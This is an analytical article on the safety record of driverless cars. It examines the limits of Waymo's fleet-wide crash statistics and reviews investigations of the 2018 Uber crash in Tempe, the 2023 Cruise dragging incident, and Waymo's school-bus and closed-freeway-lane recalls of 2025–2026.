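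The record is much weaker evidence about mistakes that seldom end in a crash. Suppose a fleet illegally passes a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, and a child steps out in front of the car one in 10,000 of those times. In 271 million miles, the fleet would break the rule about 2,700 times and would most likely hit nobody. Some failures also harm people without a collision. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must give the federal government.

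### What the totals combine

Waymo's totals combine every software version since its driverless service began. The company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a reliable comparison. Its mileage grew by about 50 million between March and June 2026, judging by the earlier total of 220 million in Waymo (2026). Showing that a version's serious-injury rate is below the human rate would take 14 million miles with no such crashes, which the fleet could cover in under a month at that pace if every car ran that version. Showing the same for deaths would take 272 million miles, or well over a year, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then. The combined average would also still look good if a new version handled one rare situation worse than the old one.

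The totals also cover only certain places and conditions. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and its five areas have no appreciable snow. Moving the fleet to another city changes the frequencies fᵢ even if the software stays the same. If people lay in the road ten times as often there, the failure in the example would cause ten times as many deaths, and nobody could have predicted that from crash records in Phoenix.

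Crash statistics measure the whole service, and the trained networks are only one part of it. Detailed maps, laser scanners, hand-written rules and remote staff who assist the cars all help to prevent crashes. Single-vehicle crashes may be nearly absent largely because the service eliminates drunk driving and speeding, which requires little understanding of the road. Fewer collisions with cyclists could mean that the networks predict cyclists' movements well, or that the cars drive slowly and have sensors facing every direction. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to intervene on the networks in simulation, for example by removing an input or altering a prediction, because no company could safely switch off its cars' laser scanners in traffic to measure their contribution.

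## Investigations of single failures

Crash totals measure how often a fleet fails but rarely show why. Investigators of a single failure can use the car's logs, which record what the software detected, where it predicted other people would go and what it planned to do. In the United States, two agencies handle most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected incidents and issues recommendations. NHTSA can demand documents from companies and receives their recall filings. A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the recall.

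### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's 2019 report on the collision reconstructs what the software made of the laser scans after that:

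| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

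Two design decisions explain the predicted paths. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate a speed, so it usually treated Herzberg as stationary, although the discarded positions together would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's path. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted the usual behaviour for that class, which for vehicles and bicycles was to continue along their lane. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

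A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at 44 mph. A correct prediction two seconds before the impact would therefore have been early enough. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had programmed it to wait another second before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

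After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This is a weak test because the engineers knew which scene the software had to handle.

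The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors and did not trace the changing classifications to training data. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles at night might well switch between classes. But even with better training data, the tracker would still have discarded earlier positions at every change of class, and the design would have made no allowance for someone crossing there.

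### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for Cruise's outside lawyers, and Cruise published the results in January 2024. The software had registered a collision but located it at the side of the car instead of the front. It therefore responded as it was programmed to after a side impact, by pulling over to clear the lane, which is sensible after a minor collision. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, so the planned manoeuvre did not account for a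 person under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. In the recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A dataset of a few million miles would probably contain no example.

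A developer can't expect a system to learn the right response to such an event from ordinary recordings, but that doesn't make missing data the cause. Exponent traced the manoeuvre to the system misjudging where the impact occurred and failing to track the woman. The pull-over was a programmed response to the misjudged impact. Engineers could have written a rule to keep the car stopped whenever a pedestrian had just disappeared in front of it, without any recorded examples.

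### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop-sign arm that swings out while children get on or off. Drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver switches off the lights and retracts the arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

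Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars were already designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. After the change, a car yielding to a school bus could wrongly infer that it was blocking the bus and had to move on.

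The cars covered by this explanation had detected the bus and were stopping or had stopped. They wrongly predicted the bus driver's intent, since a driver who has just put out the stop arm isn't trying to get past anyone. The older rule about priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until it began to receive different predictions. Waymo has not disclosed whether the new prediction method used new training data, a different network or hand-written logic.

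Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix stops the rule against blocking other vehicles from overriding the requirement to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. Waymo describes this as a change in priorities and mentions other, unspecified improvements around school buses. If the prediction itself remained wrong, it could still cause errors wherever another rule depends on it.

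The Austin school district had meanwhile recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, according to a district letter quoted by GovTech, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

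Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company refused to suspend service near schools because it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. The district told NHTSA that five more incidents happened in November, after Waymo's updates. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, which took nearly two weeks to reach the whole fleet. But CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas* mentions another incident on 1 December, when every car had the fix.

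Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on the light patterns of its buses. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of a data gap in this case, because engineers have little reason to record light patterns that their data already cover well. The data collection fits a problem with recognising active signals better than it fits the fault in the recall filing, where the car had correctly stopped for the bus. But Waymo may have collected the data as a precaution, or to test the system rather than train it.

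### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), uses video to reconstruct how the car then passed the bus.

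The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed, and a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a human driver followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no collision.

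The software had already stopped the car, correctly flagged a possible school bus, and asked a remote worker about it. The worker's answer then served as ground truth, much as an annotator's label does in training, except that the car acted on it at once. More training data might have made the software confident enough not to ask. Guarding against a wrong answer from the remote worker would require better images, a clearer procedure, or a rule that a car must not pass a possible school bus based on one person's answer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

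A network trained to predict traffic from a recording of the five human drivers would learn that vehicles often pass a stopped school bus. That prediction is accurate, but a car that planned its own driving the same way would break the law. The recorded action is again a proxy for the right one. The NTSB does not suggest that this affected Waymo's software, but it is a reason to separate training for prediction from training for planning when using such recordings.

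### Did the school bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, which examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

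The later incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, but they don't show whether it made them rarer. Waymo installed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025 and finished the fix on 17 November, about nine weeks later. Roughly 35 weeks of school passed between the fix and the query. If the fix had no effect and incidents continued at a constant weekly rate, about 80% of them would have come after it. If the fix had halved the rate, about two thirds would still have come after it. The statement that "most" incidents came after the fix is therefore consistent with both cases.

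A proper comparison needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but that figure is not public, and Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents in the query is confidential. Waymo's citation count can't replace this rate, because police issue citations for only some violations and schools close for the summer.

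The later incidents may also have other causes. If the fix corrected the rule about priority vehicles, it would not have stopped the car in January, which drove on because of the answer it received. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes as well as assess the remedy. Until it does, it remains possible that the original repair worked and that the same violation has several independent causes.

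### Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

During roadworks, cones can close a lane while the painted lines, and possibly the car's map, still show it as an ordinary lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of failures in this situation. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service identifies and responds to closures.

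On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. The first fault leaves something important out of the car's representation of the scene, while the second is an error in ranking dangers that can occur even when the car recognises the zone.

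Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Its cars returned to the freeways from 25 June.

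Waymo cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. With the 13 cars in the spring, that makes at least 24 known entries into closed lanes in seven months, and Waymo had restricted its freeway driving for part of that time.

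California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in mid-November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists three entries into construction zones near Burlingame among the department's reasons. Another car tried to pass a police cruiser that was running a traffic break, in which an officer drives slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. According to Rivers, the car briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and filed two more recalls on 19 November.

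The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy when it filed, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. Rivers counts 4,488 vehicles in each of the two recalls, across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record mentions another report that gives 3,871. The June filing, which covered only the fifth generation, has the same number, so the reporter may have copied it from there.

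The second recall concerns police and other emergency workers who direct traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Apparently, the software stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer detect the person who gave it. A human driver would assume that an officer behind a passing lorry still wants the traffic to wait. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

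Waymo maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, and the fleet's record on surface streets supports this. But that record excludes freeways, so it can't resolve the DMV's concern about construction workers there.

Neither the DMV's published reasons nor Waymo's June filing mentions training data. Poor coverage of roadworks in the training data could cause a failure to recognise a construction zone, because roadworks vary in cones, signs, lighting and layout. Waymo's remedy suggests that maps may also have contributed, since better information about planned closures would help even a car that misread every sign on the ramp.

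### Signals and people that change the usual rules

In the Waymo cases, a temporary signal overrode a rule that applies almost all the time. Cars may normally use a marked freeway lane, pass a stationary bus, overtake a slow vehicle and drive on when the way ahead is clear, but not when cones, a stop arm or an officer's raised hand indicate otherwise. Nearly every example of ordinary driving follows the usual rule, so a network trained on such examples can have a very low average error while giving the exceptions too little weight.

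The people involved were also behaving in ways unusual for their category of road user. Herzberg was on foot in a traffic lane with a bicycle beside her. The woman in San Francisco was under a car, and the police driver in the traffic break was deliberately blocking the freeway. A prediction based on how such road users normally behave would be wrong for each of them. The bus drivers in Austin and Atlanta are a less obvious example, because school bus drivers ordinarily stop to let children off. The cars' predictions may have been suited to a city bus, whose driver wants to pull out again as soon as possible, but Waymo hasn't said so.

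Uber's tracker and Waymo's handling of police directions may share another weakness, which is that both discarded information the car still needed. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when it reclassified her, and Waymo's apparently discarded an officer's instruction when the officer disappeared from view. More recordings of pedestrians or police officers would not help much if the software continued to discard recent information about them.

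Waymo's repairs seem to have been narrower than the problems. After the April failures, Waymo improved its response to closures like those in Phoenix, where the cars had missed signs on a ramp. In May, the cars went between cones from the adjacent lane. The June update addressed construction zones more broadly, yet cars entered closed lanes again within about three months of its completion. Engineers may have corrected the examples they had without the cars learning the general idea of a closed road. But Waymo describes the autumn incidents only as "unusual circumstances", so they may have had a new cause, such as errors in the maps or in the June software.

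A fair test of a repair would therefore use situations that differ from the original failure. For school buses, engineers could vary the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the weather and the type of bus, and include human drivers who pass illegally. They could check whether the car stays stopped in combinations they did not use to develop the fix. Re-running the original incident, as Uber did, is necessary but shows only that the fix works in that one scene.

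### How far such cases can be trusted

None of the investigators in these four cases tied the failure to training data, partly because they rarely have access to it. In its letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA made twelve detailed requests. They cover video, the predicted paths of other road users, every relevant design change since March 2020, the role of remote assistance and how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses. NHTSA did not ask what the networks were trained on, how many stopped school buses the data contained or who labelled them. Waymo's answers could therefore show that a prediction was wrong without showing why the network had learned to make it.

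The recall filings have a similar gap. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank in both the school bus recall and the June freeway recall. It explained the school bus fault in some detail elsewhere on the form, but its description of the freeway fault joins alternatives with "and/or". Waymo writes these filings itself and must report defects truthfully, but it decides how much engineering detail to include, and a fault in a named software release sounds more contained than a general weakness in what its networks have learned.

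Several of these failures have a better-supported explanation than a data gap. The pull-over at Cruise was a programmed response to an impact whose location the car got wrong, and Uber's engineers had chosen to discard old positions. Waymo attributes the first school bus incidents to a rule acting on changed predictions. In January, a remote worker gave the wrong answer. Poor data may still have contributed, because a network trained with better coverage might have given the rule a correct prediction. But someone who blames the data has to show that different data would have changed the outcome.

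Engineers inside a company could do this by counting the relevant training examples, adding more, retraining the same network, and running both versions on recorded encounters that neither had seen, with the rules and maps unchanged. If only the version with more examples stayed behind the bus, the data gap would be a well-supported cause. They could also use a probe and an intervention, as in the earlier driving experiments, to tell whether the car missed the stop arm or detected it and drove on for another reason. In those experiments, signs of danger also appeared late, much as they did in the Uber log, but in Tempe investigators could trace the delay to specific design decisions.

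Investigators also see only cases that went wrong. Waymo's cars may have stopped correctly for thousands of school buses in Austin. Without records of such successes, investigators cannot tell whether temporary signals and people in unusual roles are more dangerous for these cars than other rare situations, or only produce more memorable failures. A lane closure that confuses a car on an empty road at night may leave no public record.

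Some failures are also much easier to record than others. The bus in the January incident had exterior cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop arms, and the Austin district counts the violations. Most temporary road signs have no comparable camera, so the number of known school bus incidents partly reflects how closely the district was watching.
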